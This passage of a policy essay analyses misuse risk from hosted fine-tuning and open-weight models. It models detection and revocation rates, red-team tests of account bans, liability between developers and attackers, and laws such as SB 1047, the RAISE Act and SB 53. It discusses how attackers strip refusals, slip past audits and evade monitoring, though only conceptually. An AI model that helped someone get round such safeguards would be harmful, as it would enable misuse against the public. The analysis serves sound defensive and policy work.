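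Checking who the customers are can therefore matter more than improving the auditor. Suppose the provider sells fine-tuning only to businesses it has vetted, and this cuts the number of malicious jobs from 20 to two. The same auditor then catches one and misses one, so one attacker gets through instead of ten, even though only about one flag in a thousand is now genuine. A critic who cites the high proportion of false alarms has identified a real burden on customers and staff, but the risk estimate should be based on how many attackers get through.

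### Whether revocation comes in time

An attacker whose job passes still has to use the model on the provider's servers, where the provider can notice and cut them off. Suppose it detects misuse at a constant rate r per day and revokes access immediately, and that the harm requires T days of access. The chance of escaping notice during a short time dt is 1 − r dt. Multiplying those chances together over T days gives the probability that the attacker finishes first:

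$$P(\text{attacker finishes first}) = e^{-rT}$$

| Daily detection rate | Harm needs 1 day | Harm needs 7 days | Harm needs 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.02 | 98% | 87% | 55% |
| r = 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| r = 0.5 | 61% | 3% | almost 0% |

At r = 0.1, detection takes ten days on average. An attacker who needs the model for 30 days has a 5% chance of finishing, while one who needs it for a single day has a 90% chance.

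Revocation is good protection against sustained use. A fraud ring that relies on a model to write to its victims every day has to stop, or find another model, when the provider closes its account. Revocation does much less about information that someone can copy at once, because deleting the fine-tuned model doesn't delete the instructions a customer saved on the first afternoon.

The number of requests can matter more than the number of days. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful request, an attacker who needs 60 requests has about a 5% chance of making them all unnoticed, while one who needs five has a 77% chance. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a threshold. They found the argument difficult to make where a small number of requests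 can cause significant harm, and they left fast-moving harms as an open question.

Real revocation is also slower than the formula assumes. If the provider gives a warning and waits w days before cutting off access, the attacker's chance of finishing becomes

$$e^{-r(T-w)} \quad \text{for } T > w$$

and anyone who needs w days or less is certain to finish. With r = 0.1 and a seven-day wait, the chance for a 30-day project rises from 5% to 10%, and for a seven-day project from 50% to 100%. This is too pessimistic about OpenAI, which returns errors during the warning period, and about Microsoft, which doesn't promise severe abusers a warning. Still, a reviewer should count the days from the first harmful request to the loss of access, and not stop counting at the first alert.

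Some attackers may never attract attention at all. If monitoring is blind to a fraction u of them, the chance of finishing is

$$u + (1-u)\,e^{-rT}$$

If u is 20%, the figure for a 30-day project rises from 5% to 24%, and it never falls below 20% however long the project takes. The most skilled attackers are probably overrepresented in that group, and they may also be able to do the most damage.

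Combining the audit and revocation gives a rough idea of how much credit a provider could earn. If half of the attackers pass the audit and r is 0.1, about 2.5% of attackers complete a 30-day project and about 45% complete a one-day project. The same controls reduce the risk by more than 97% for the longer project but by only 55% for the shorter one, so an assessor who applies a single discount for "monitoring" to every kind of harm will badly misjudge at least some of them. The calculation also assumes that the chances of passing the audit and of avoiding revocation are independent. Someone careful enough to pass the audit is likely to be careful afterwards, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

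Providers do find and remove serious misusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Some involved suspected state-sponsored groups. But no one can work out r or u from a list of people a provider caught, because the list leaves out everyone the provider missed. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable cases and that they aren't typical.

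Disruption can also come late. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, in which attackers used its coding tool to try to break into roughly thirty organizations. Stopping the campaign presumably protected later targets, but it did not help any organizations the attackers may have already broken into.

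### What a provider would have to publish

Defenders of worst-case assessment can accept all of this and still argue that credit for monitoring and revocation should depend on measured performance. They would lower a provider's risk estimate only if it showed how often and how quickly its controls work, and would give no credit for merely listing them.

This is a reasonable demand, since OpenAI makes a similar one of itself. Its Preparedness Framework calls for a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a threshold that the safeguard has to meet. In the framework's example for monitoring, a developer might need to show that monitors stop or catch malicious users within an acceptable time, before those users reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". A reviewer could ask for evidence of nearly the same claim.

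Henderson and colleagues argue in a Stanford HAI brief that customization undermines guardrails. This is a strong objection to relying on refusal training, but a weaker one to relying on an audit or a monitoring system that runs outside the model, if the provider has measurements showing that the system works.

The Microsoft and OpenAI documents describe categories, thresholds and procedures but give no detection rates, false positive rates or typical times to revocation. Anthropic has come closer to providing such figures, for ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which Claude gets a short instruction, after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

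Those are the right sort of figures, but a reviewer can't apply them to a fine-tuning service. They measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both systems overlook doesn't count as a miss. They also describe Anthropic's own model. If a provider used the method on a customer's fine-tuned model, the customer would have altered the model that judges the conversation.

Bans are harder to measure than classifiers, because testers who keep losing their accounts can't do much testing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer pay a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and let them keep their accounts. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the provider's identity checks.

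The result is an estimate of how much longer an attack takes with the safeguards on. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a day that an attacker would make to an unprotected model, and E(n) the extra time needed to get n requests past the safeguards. Then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{n}{Q} + E(n)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{n}{Q}\right)$$

where p is the chance of success after a given time. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. If a project takes 30 days without safeguards and they add 60, the attacker needs 90. Suppose all 20 attackers would work for 30 days but only five would keep going for 90. The safeguards then stop 15 of them, or three-quarters.

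That answer depends on how patient attackers are, which the developer has to estimate by asking experts. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also designed it to represent novices with less than $30,000, so developers shouldn't use it to justify a discount in an assessment that assumes a well-funded laboratory.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to say which attackers their safeguards should stop, to have outsiders gather or check the evidence, and to repeat the assessment regularly. Applied to hosted fine-tuning, and combined with the calculations above, this suggests that a provider seeking a lower estimate should publish:

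- the harms and the kinds of attacker that its checks address;
- the detection rate for malicious test jobs involving those harms, with the number of jobs and who designed them;
- the false positive rate on real customers' jobs, and what happened to the flagged jobs on review;
- the time from the first harmful request to the loss of access, including any warning period and the slowest cases;
- the time a banned customer needs to get back in;
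- the share of fine-tuned models that run with weakened filters or without human review;
- the date of the tests and the models they covered.

A provider can publish all of this without revealing how its detectors work, and the Institute accepts that public versions may need redactions. Providers can reasonably keep the detection rules secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold the rates too.

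A reviewer using these figures should allow for small samples. If a provider caught 20 of 40 malicious test jobs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 34% to 66%. A cautious reviewer would therefore reduce the estimated number of successful attackers by a third, near the low end of that range, and would reduce it by half only if a larger test confirmed the 50% rate.

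If the provider has published nothing, the reviewer should keep the unprotected figure and, under the two-figure standard, mark the protected one as unknown. It is still reasonable to lower the estimate modestly for harms that take weeks of access, because even a host with poor monitoring can shut a model down after a call from the police or a victim. The reviewer should not lower the estimate for a harm that needs only an afternoon's worth of answers.

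## Separate the developer's responsibility from the attacker's

Someone who strips a model's safeguards and uses it to plan an attack is guilty of that attack. Yet a worst-case assessment of the developer's model includes the expected damage. One could object that this blames the developer for someone else's crime, and that the estimate should be lower because the harm depends on the attacker's own choice.

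The objection mixes up three questions:

- Prediction: how much harm will follow if the developer offers the model in this way?
- Blame: who acted wrongly?
- Duty: who should have to prevent the harm?

A risk estimate answers only the question of prediction.

### Why guilt doesn't change the prediction

In the earlier example, 200 people a year attempted a crime, and the worst-case variant added $2 million of expected harm. All 200 are criminals, and the $2 million is a forecast of what their crimes will cost. If a court convicted them all, the victims would still have lost the same amount. If the assessment subtracted the harm that is the attackers' fault, it would show zero harm for every model whose danger comes from misuse, and would be useless for comparing models.

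The threat of punishment may deter some people, which would lower the predicted harm. If prosecutions deterred 50 of the 200, the added harm would fall to $1.5 million. But an assessor who claims that reduction needs evidence of deterrence, and people who run a downloaded model at home are hard to catch.

The developer's duty depends on what it could do about the harm and what that would cost, so a high prediction doesn't settle the duty either. Suppose two models each add $2 million of expected harm a year. A provider hosts one of them and could stop 45% of the attackers with the audit and review described in the previous section, which would prevent about $900,000 of harm. The other is an open-weight model that the attackers have already downloaded. Its developer would prevent nothing by spending the same money on audits, so only the host has a reason to start them.

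### Four cases

#### A hosted fine-tune the provider could have refused

A customer uploads a dataset about breaking into hospital networks, and the provider trains a model on it. The customer is to blame for any attack that follows, but the provider shares the blame if it never checked the data. The provider also has a strong duty to prevent the harm, since it receives the dataset before anyone can use the trained model and can refuse to train on it.

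That duty has limits, because even a well-run audit misses some malicious jobs and flags many legitimate ones. The prediction should include the attackers who get through, even when the provider has done everything it should.

#### A modified open-weight model

A developer publishes a model's weights, a hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the result, and a stranger uses it for fraud. Once the weights are public, the developer can't stop the hobbyist or the stranger. The stranger is most clearly to blame, since the hobbyist may only have wanted a chatbot that would write violent fiction.

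Leaving the harm out of the estimate for that reason would be a mistake. The developer could have predicted before the release that someone would remove the refusals, given that 10a Labs found thousands of models with their refusals removed. It could also have filtered the training data, or hosted the model instead of publishing it. Whether it should have done so depends partly on the benefits of open release, which a risk estimate doesn't measure. A reviewer who thinks those benefits justify the release should say so and leave the estimate as it is.

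#### Stolen weights

A developer whose model weights are stolen is also a victim of crime. If theft would lead to $50 million of expected harm and has a 2% chance of happening this year, it adds $1 million to the estimate. Better security that cut the chance to 1% would reduce this to $500,000. The developer therefore has a duty to protect the weights, and doing so is a good reason to lower the estimate, but the thief's guilt isn't a reason to lower it.

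#### An honest customer

If a bank fine-tunes a hosted model on its customer-service transcripts, the model may become more willing to answer harmful requests, as happened in the 2023 experiment when models were fine-tuned on ordinary datasets.

No attacker altered this model, so an assessor can't shift the responsibility to one. The bank used the service as intended and may have no way of noticing the change. The provider can test refusals before and after training and warn the bank, so it should bear most of the responsibility even if nobody deserves blame. If a user of the bank's chatbot later exploits the weakness, that user is to blame for the misuse but didn't cause the weakness.

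### Regulating uses instead of models

AI researcher Jeremy Howard has argued that the duty should fall on the people who use models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) opposes proposals to license and monitor the development of powerful models, rather than worst-case tests, but its reasoning also applies to those tests. A model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone uses it, so in Howard's view developing one can't be harmful. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm, and when someone misuses one, "the tool-maker doesn't get in trouble".

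Howard would regulate high-risk applications and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could use benchtop DNA printers to make pathogens, he would want the printers secured. Howard also fears that rules on the models themselves would leave a few companies with full access to the most powerful technology and everyone else with a restricted version.

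Howard's argument is about duty, and it assumes that the worst-case risk is fairly high. If nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, then its worst-case variant is dangerous. Howard also thinks people will get hold of closed models' weights through bribery, blackmail and other kinds of theft, which would raise the risk estimate for those models. A reviewer could therefore accept the whole essay and have no reason to lower the risk estimate.

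An assessor should lower the estimate of added harm if the printers have been secured, but not if securing them is only a proposal. In the example with 200 attempts, suppose better security halved each attempt's chance of success, from 0.5% to 0.25% with the variant and from 0.4% to 0.2% without it. The added harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million.

Howard's position, as a view about duty, fits some of the four cases better than others. The comparison with a pen works fairly well for open weights, because a pen manufacturer can't supervise its customers either. It works badly for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider does the training itself and can refuse. In the last case, rules on use would also put most of the burden on the bank, even though the bank knows less than the provider about what happened to the model. Liability after the event is weak protection against mass-casualty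 attacks, because no attacker could compensate the victims.

### Regulating the people who modify models

A downstream developer is anyone who modifies a model that someone else built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether downstream developers should have legal obligations of their own. They can raise risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and they can do either by accident.

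Developers can substantially change a finished model at little cost. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving such models. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. There are also many downstream developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

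Verified cases of harm from model modifications were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. Williams and colleagues compare three ways for policymakers to respond.

| Option | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | They must register and test their modified models | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous modification | The rules burden many small firms, which may know little about the underlying model |
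| Regulate the original developers | They must vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and revoke access | Several developers say they already do some of this | Many of the rules are impractical for open weights, and developers may ban useful modifications |
| Add no new regulation | Governments issue voluntary guidance or clarify tort law, under which people can sue for harm | The legal regime stays narrow | Few may follow the guidance, and tort law imposes liability only after harm |

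They recommend that governments issue guidance for both original and downstream developers. Any regulation of original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and, where feasible, to guard against changes that would make the risk unacceptable. Policymakers should then watch for harm from modified models, and regulate some downstream developers directly if those measures aren't enough. The original developer would therefore have to predict what others will do with its model, which is the purpose of a worst-case assessment, but wouldn't be blamed for what they do.

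Williams and colleagues also suggest criteria for which downstream developers to regulate. The law would already have to cover the original model, and the developer must have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Developers who met these criteria would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

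These criteria would cover a hobbyist who strips the refusals from a regulated open-weight model. They would not cover the bank unless it had reason to suspect a problem. A thief would meet them but would be unlikely to register, so the main benefit in that case would be giving the authorities another ground for acting.

The proposal includes a possible exemption that makes worst-case testing useful to downstream developers. If the original developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even with the safeguards removed, the people who modify it might not need to do anything, which could save them a lot of paperwork.

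If regulations cover only the original developer, it might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it isn't allowed to do itself. A reviewer should check who controls the company that made a dangerous variant before treating that company as independent.

#### How a rule for one company changes another's effort

The division of duties can change the prediction, because companies adjust their own safety work to what the law requires of others. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two companies. A general-purpose developer builds a model and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for some use and brings it to a final level β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the developer gets a share δ of that revenue. In the simplest version, the two companies' profits are

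$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where G is the developer, D is the specialist, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of their safety work. The squares make each additional unit of safety more expensive than the last. The table gives the results when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
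|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the rule backfires. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 regardless, so it stops spending on safety and makes more money. The specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit, and the finished product is less safe than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the specialist backfires however the companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

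When the rules cover both companies, safety doubles and both make more money than before. Each wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding.

This model describes honest businesses that earn money from safety. The specialist can add to the developer's safety work but can't undo it, so the model includes no attackers or banks that weaken safeguards by accident. It supports the narrower point that if an assessor lowers an estimate because a new law binds downstream developers, the reviewer should ask whether the original developer has cut back its own safety work in response.

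### How lawmakers have divided the burden

#### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An early version would have put something like a worst-case test into law. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model's "hazardous capabilities" included those that would appear only after fine-tuning or other later changes. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model covered by the bill. Under that wording, a developer couldn't have excused its model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model that the bill also covered.

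A later text of the bill, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that versions with less fine-tuning remained "derivatives" of the original. A developer couldn't offer a covered model or a derivative to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm.

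The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had a seven-figure budget, so anything they made from a covered model would have counted as a derivative under the bill. The bill would therefore have placed a heavy duty on original developers and given them good reason to run worst-case tests.

#### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act recognizes that people can modify a general-purpose model into a new one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider, with their own legal obligations, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

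For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, close to the figure in SB 1047. Few people will cross it. If fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, most fine-tunes fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 30. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to have obligations.

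A computing threshold is a reasonable way to find companies large enough to do a provider's paperwork, but it is a poor way to decide which variants belong in a risk estimate, because removing refusals takes very little computing. If an assessor leaves out a variant because its maker isn't a provider under EU law, the reviewer should ask the assessor to include it.

#### New York's clause on human attackers

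New York's RAISE Act came closest to writing the objection into law. In an early draft, which the New York State Senate printed as S. 6953-A, harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version that the governor signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was more favorable to developers. It set three conditions, all of which had to hold:

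- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

These are sensible conditions for deciding blame. The last one distinguishes the four cases quite well, because a host can refuse a job and a developer can protect its weights, but nobody can recall a published model.

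But the legislature put them in the definition of "critical harm", which other parts of the Act relied on. Developers had to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A developer could have argued that the test needn't cover attacks that were possible but not probable. Yet an attack with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, which a prediction has to include.

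The legislature then replaced the whole article. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The new text, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), omits the clause on human attackers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One listed danger is expert-level help with a biological or other such weapon, which presupposes someone who wants to make one. The definition of "deploy" also covers making a model available for others to modify. On a plain reading, a developer can't leave out a danger just because someone else would do the fine-tuning or carry out the attack.

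The amendment brought the definition closer to a prediction but weakened the duty. The December version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a first violation could cost $10 million. The amended version requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and a first violation can cost at most $1 million. They must also describe how they secure unreleased weights. But theft of the weights is in itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, whereas the December version also covered thefts that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

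#### California's current law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, takes much the same approach. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as identical to the one in New York's amended Act, and notes that neither law uses the "substantial factor" or "probable consequence" tests.

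Fine-tuning counts toward the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's amended Act has the same rule and applies only to people who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. It therefore doesn't cover hobbyists or ordinary business customers, and the duties stay with the companies that train the largest models.

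An assessment written to satisfy these two laws can still be lower than a full prediction, because the shared definition leaves some harms out:

- Information doesn't count if people can get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude). This is a version of marginal risk in which the developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's model.
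- A cyberattack counts under the heading of harmful conduct only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs a stripped model through a break-in may fall outside the definition, however much damage results.

These exclusions may be reasonable limits on what a law should require. But if a developer cites its legal filing as evidence that a worst-case estimate is too high, the reviewer should first check whether the filing and the estimate cover the same harms.

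### When responsibility does change the figure

Blame matters if the assessment is meant to estimate what the developer will have to pay. Suppose a variant adds $2 million of expected harm a year and courts would make the developer pay for a tenth of it. An insurer should use the developer's expected bill of $200,000 a year, while a regulator deciding whether the public is safe enough should use the full $2 million.

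The gap could be large. Williams and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury, partly because developers know much more about how their models work. A contract between the original and downstream developers can also shift the cost from one to the other. New York's amended Act does not stop developers from arguing that someone else was responsible, or relieve them of their duties under other laws. If such an argument succeeds in court, it reduces what the developer owes but not the harm to the victims, so a reviewer should count it only when estimating liability.

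## Weigh the cost to providers that offer customization

In the earlier example, a provider's access-matched estimate rose from 10 to 35 when it began offering fine-tuning, while a competitor with an equally capable model but no fine-tuning service would have stayed at 10. The first provider could complain that it got a worse safety rating for offering a service that is useful to thousands of honest customers.

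The estimate of 35 measures what attackers can get from the model, which doesn't depend on how many customers are honest. The benefits to honest customers are a reason to accept more risk, so they belong in the decision about whether to offer the service. A reviewer who subtracts those benefits from the estimate hides how much risk the decision-maker is accepting. The complaint is stronger when an assessor gives no credit for offering fine-tuning safely, because doing so then doesn't improve the provider's rating.

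### What honest customers gain and lose

In a 2025 report that the software company Tessl quotes, OpenAI advertised fine-tuning by comparing it to getting a suit tailored instead of buying one from a store. The research that Williams and colleagues cite on improving finished models suggests the benefits can be large. But that research also covered techniques other than fine-tuning, and benchmark scores don't measure how much a customer saves.

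A customer's gain from fine-tuning depends on the best model available without it. Suppose an insurer sorts a million claims a year, and each mistake costs $4 to fix. A general model gets 5% wrong and a fine-tuned one gets 3% wrong, so fine-tuning prevents 20,000 mistakes and saves $80,000. If a newer general model gets only 3.2% wrong, the fine-tuned one saves just $8,000. A provider that cites benefits to customers should compare its fine-tuned models with current general models, including its competitors'.

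Honest customers are hurt when a safety check rejects their jobs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned to turn questions about data into analysis plans had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that model failed too. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably in the checks.

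A check can correctly flag a job even when the customer has done nothing wrong, because harmless data can also weaken refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent. A provider should therefore repeat a failed test before it rejects a job, and audits like those of Egler and colleagues are cheap enough to repeat.

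The total cost can be roughly estimated from the example in the section on monitoring, where the provider wrongly flagged about 1,000 honest jobs a year and a second review cleared all but ten. If a delay costs each cleared customer $500, they lose about $500,000 in total. If each of the ten wrongly banned customers loses the insurer's $80,000, that adds $800,000. On these assumptions, a good appeals process would be worth more to customers than faster reviews. These losses don't make the fine-tuned models less dangerous, so the reviewer should report the $1.3 million next to the risk estimate without changing the estimate.

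### How one safety index scores fine-tuning

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). One indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", measures whether a company prevents fine-tuning from removing a model's built-in safety measures.

The indicator distinguishes hosted fine-tuning from publishing weights, which lets users disable every protection unless the model resists tampering. The institute clearly prefers hosting, which it says keeps core safety filters active "while enabling responsible customization". The table shows what it recorded for each company up to November 8, 2025, and what had changed by June 3, 2026, the cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). "Flagship" means the main model the institute assessed.

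| Company | November 2025 | Changes by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flagship weights private; hosted fine-tuning of the older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, with safety measures | None, apart from a newer flagship |
| OpenAI | Flagship weights private; gpt-oss weights public, with no tamper resistance; hosted fine-tuning of three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini | Fine-tuning service closed to new users |
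| Google DeepMind | Flagship weights private; Gemma weights public, with no tamper resistance; hosted fine-tuning of five Gemini models, including the flagship, with safety measures | Hosted fine-tuning of four Gemini models, not including the new flagship |
| Meta | Flagship weights public, with no tamper resistance | New flagship's weights private |
| xAI | Flagship weights private; weights of the old Grok 1 public, with no tamper resistance | None, apart from a newer flagship |
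| DeepSeek | Flagship weights public, with no tamper resistance | None, apart from a newer flagship |
| Z.ai | Flagship weights public, with no tamper resistance | None, apart from a newer flagship |
| Alibaba Cloud | Flagship weights private; other Qwen weights public, with no tamper resistance | None, apart from newer models |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Flagship weights public, with no tamper resistance |

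This indicator belongs to a group called "Current Harms". Expert reviewers read the evidence and give each company one letter grade for the whole group, weighing the indicators as they see fit. The institute doesn't publish a grade for this indicator alone. It averages the reviewers' grades for each of six such groups, then averages the groups to get an overall score.

The 2026 edition kept the indicator's definition but added two others to the group, on safety incidents and military use, for a total of nine. If reviewers weighted the indicators in the group equally, this one's share of the overall score would have fallen from 1/42 to 1/54. Raising a company's grade on it from an F to an A+, a difference of 4.3 points, would then have added about 0.10 to the company's overall score in 2025 and 0.08 in 2026. The 2025 increase was enough to reorder some lower-ranked companies, but not the top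 three.

Reviewers don't seem to have penalized companies for hosting fine-tuning. In 2025, the three companies with a recorded fine-tuning service had the three best scores for Current Harms: Anthropic with 2.43, Google DeepMind with 2.10 and OpenAI with 1.77. xAI had no recorded service and came last with 0.57. Those scores also reflect safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking, so they don't show that offering fine-tuning helped. But the institute didn't mention fine-tuning in its published findings on Current Harms in either year, which suggests it had little effect on the scores.

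As written, the indicator penalizes providers for missing safeguards, not for offering fine-tuning. If anything, the institute is too generous to hosted fine-tuning, because it assumes that core guardrails survive. In the 2023 experiment, refusals mostly didn't. Filters outside the model can survive fine-tuning, but the institute reports only that safety measures are "in place", not how well they work.

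A provider could still lose out because the evidence is uneven. The institute notes safety measures for Anthropic's and Google's services but none for OpenAI's, although OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models before customers can use them. A panel reviewer might have concluded from the omission that OpenAI had no safeguards. The institute also treats fine-tuning as unavailable if a company publishes nothing about it, so a company that quietly sold the service to a few customers would look the same as one that didn't offer it.

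The same group of indicators also counts one benefit of customization. Under user privacy, the institute considers whether customers can run a company's most capable model on their own machines, which requires access to the weights. In 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai got a "yes" there for releasing their weights, the same decision that counted against them under fine-tuning. The published grade combines the two, so a reader can't tell how much risk the panel saw in public weights or how much it valued the privacy. Someone using the index in a risk assessment should therefore work from each company's entries instead of the letter grades.

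### Why OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI's decision to wind down fine-tuning could be taken as proof that safety assessments drive providers out of the business. OpenAI closed the service to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Starting January 6, 2027, it will accept no new jobs.

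Fine-tuned models are available only as long as their base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, so a customer who fine-tunes one of them on January 5 can use the result for nine days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

According to Tessl, OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers by pointing to its newest models. Tessl summarizes the reason as frontier models reducing the need for fine-tuning. That is a commercial reason, and it fits the insurer example, where a better general model removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Customers have guessed at other motives. One poster in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power.

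OpenAI gave only three months' notice before retiring the two GPT-4.1 models, although it normally promises at least six months for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it doesn't say that either applied here. It also gave three months' notice for some text-to-speech models, so the short notice is weak evidence of a safety problem.

There is therefore no good evidence that a worst-case assessment caused the closure. OpenAI may have had safety reasons it hasn't disclosed, but a critic who blames the closure on overly harsh testing needs evidence beyond the dates.

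The closure should lower risk estimates for OpenAI's service, but not immediately. An attacker who already has a fine-tuned model can keep using it after January 6 unless OpenAI detects the misuse. If the figures in the earlier example described OpenAI, an assessor should keep the figure at 35 until the last base model shuts down, then return it to 10.

#### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

Of the companies in the 2026 index, Google offered new customers the widest choice of models to fine-tune. As of June 3, these were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. Customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. The models both companies offered for fine-tuning were well behind their flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Microsoft has its own fine-tuning service for OpenAI's models, with the checks described earlier.

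Cloud companies can also host fine-tuning of open-weight models. If one developer closes its fine-tuning service, an attacker can therefore still use another host, which may or may not check the data, or download a model and fine-tune it without any provider watching.

### Whether closing a service moves misuse elsewhere

Critics of strict treatment can argue that discouraging hosted fine-tuning makes things worse, because attackers will move to open models, where no provider can monitor them. This would be a good reason to keep offering it if enough attackers moved and could do enough harm with open models.

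Suppose that everyone who would misuse the service tries it while it is open, and that the provider stops a share d of them. The rest, 1 − d, get through. If the service closes, a share s of the attackers go elsewhere, and each does c times as much harm as they would have done with the hosted model. Closing the service reduces harm only if

$$s \times c < 1 - d$$

Two hypothetical cases have opposite results. Each starts with 20 attackers, and one unit of harm is the harm one attacker could do with the hosted model.

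| | Help with biological weapons | Help with fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Share the provider stops (d) | 45% | 90% |
| Share who move elsewhere (s) | 60% | 90% |
| Relative harm elsewhere (c) | 0.5 | 1 |
| s × c | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 − d | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Harm with the service open | 11 | 2 |
| Harm with the service closed | 6 | 18 |

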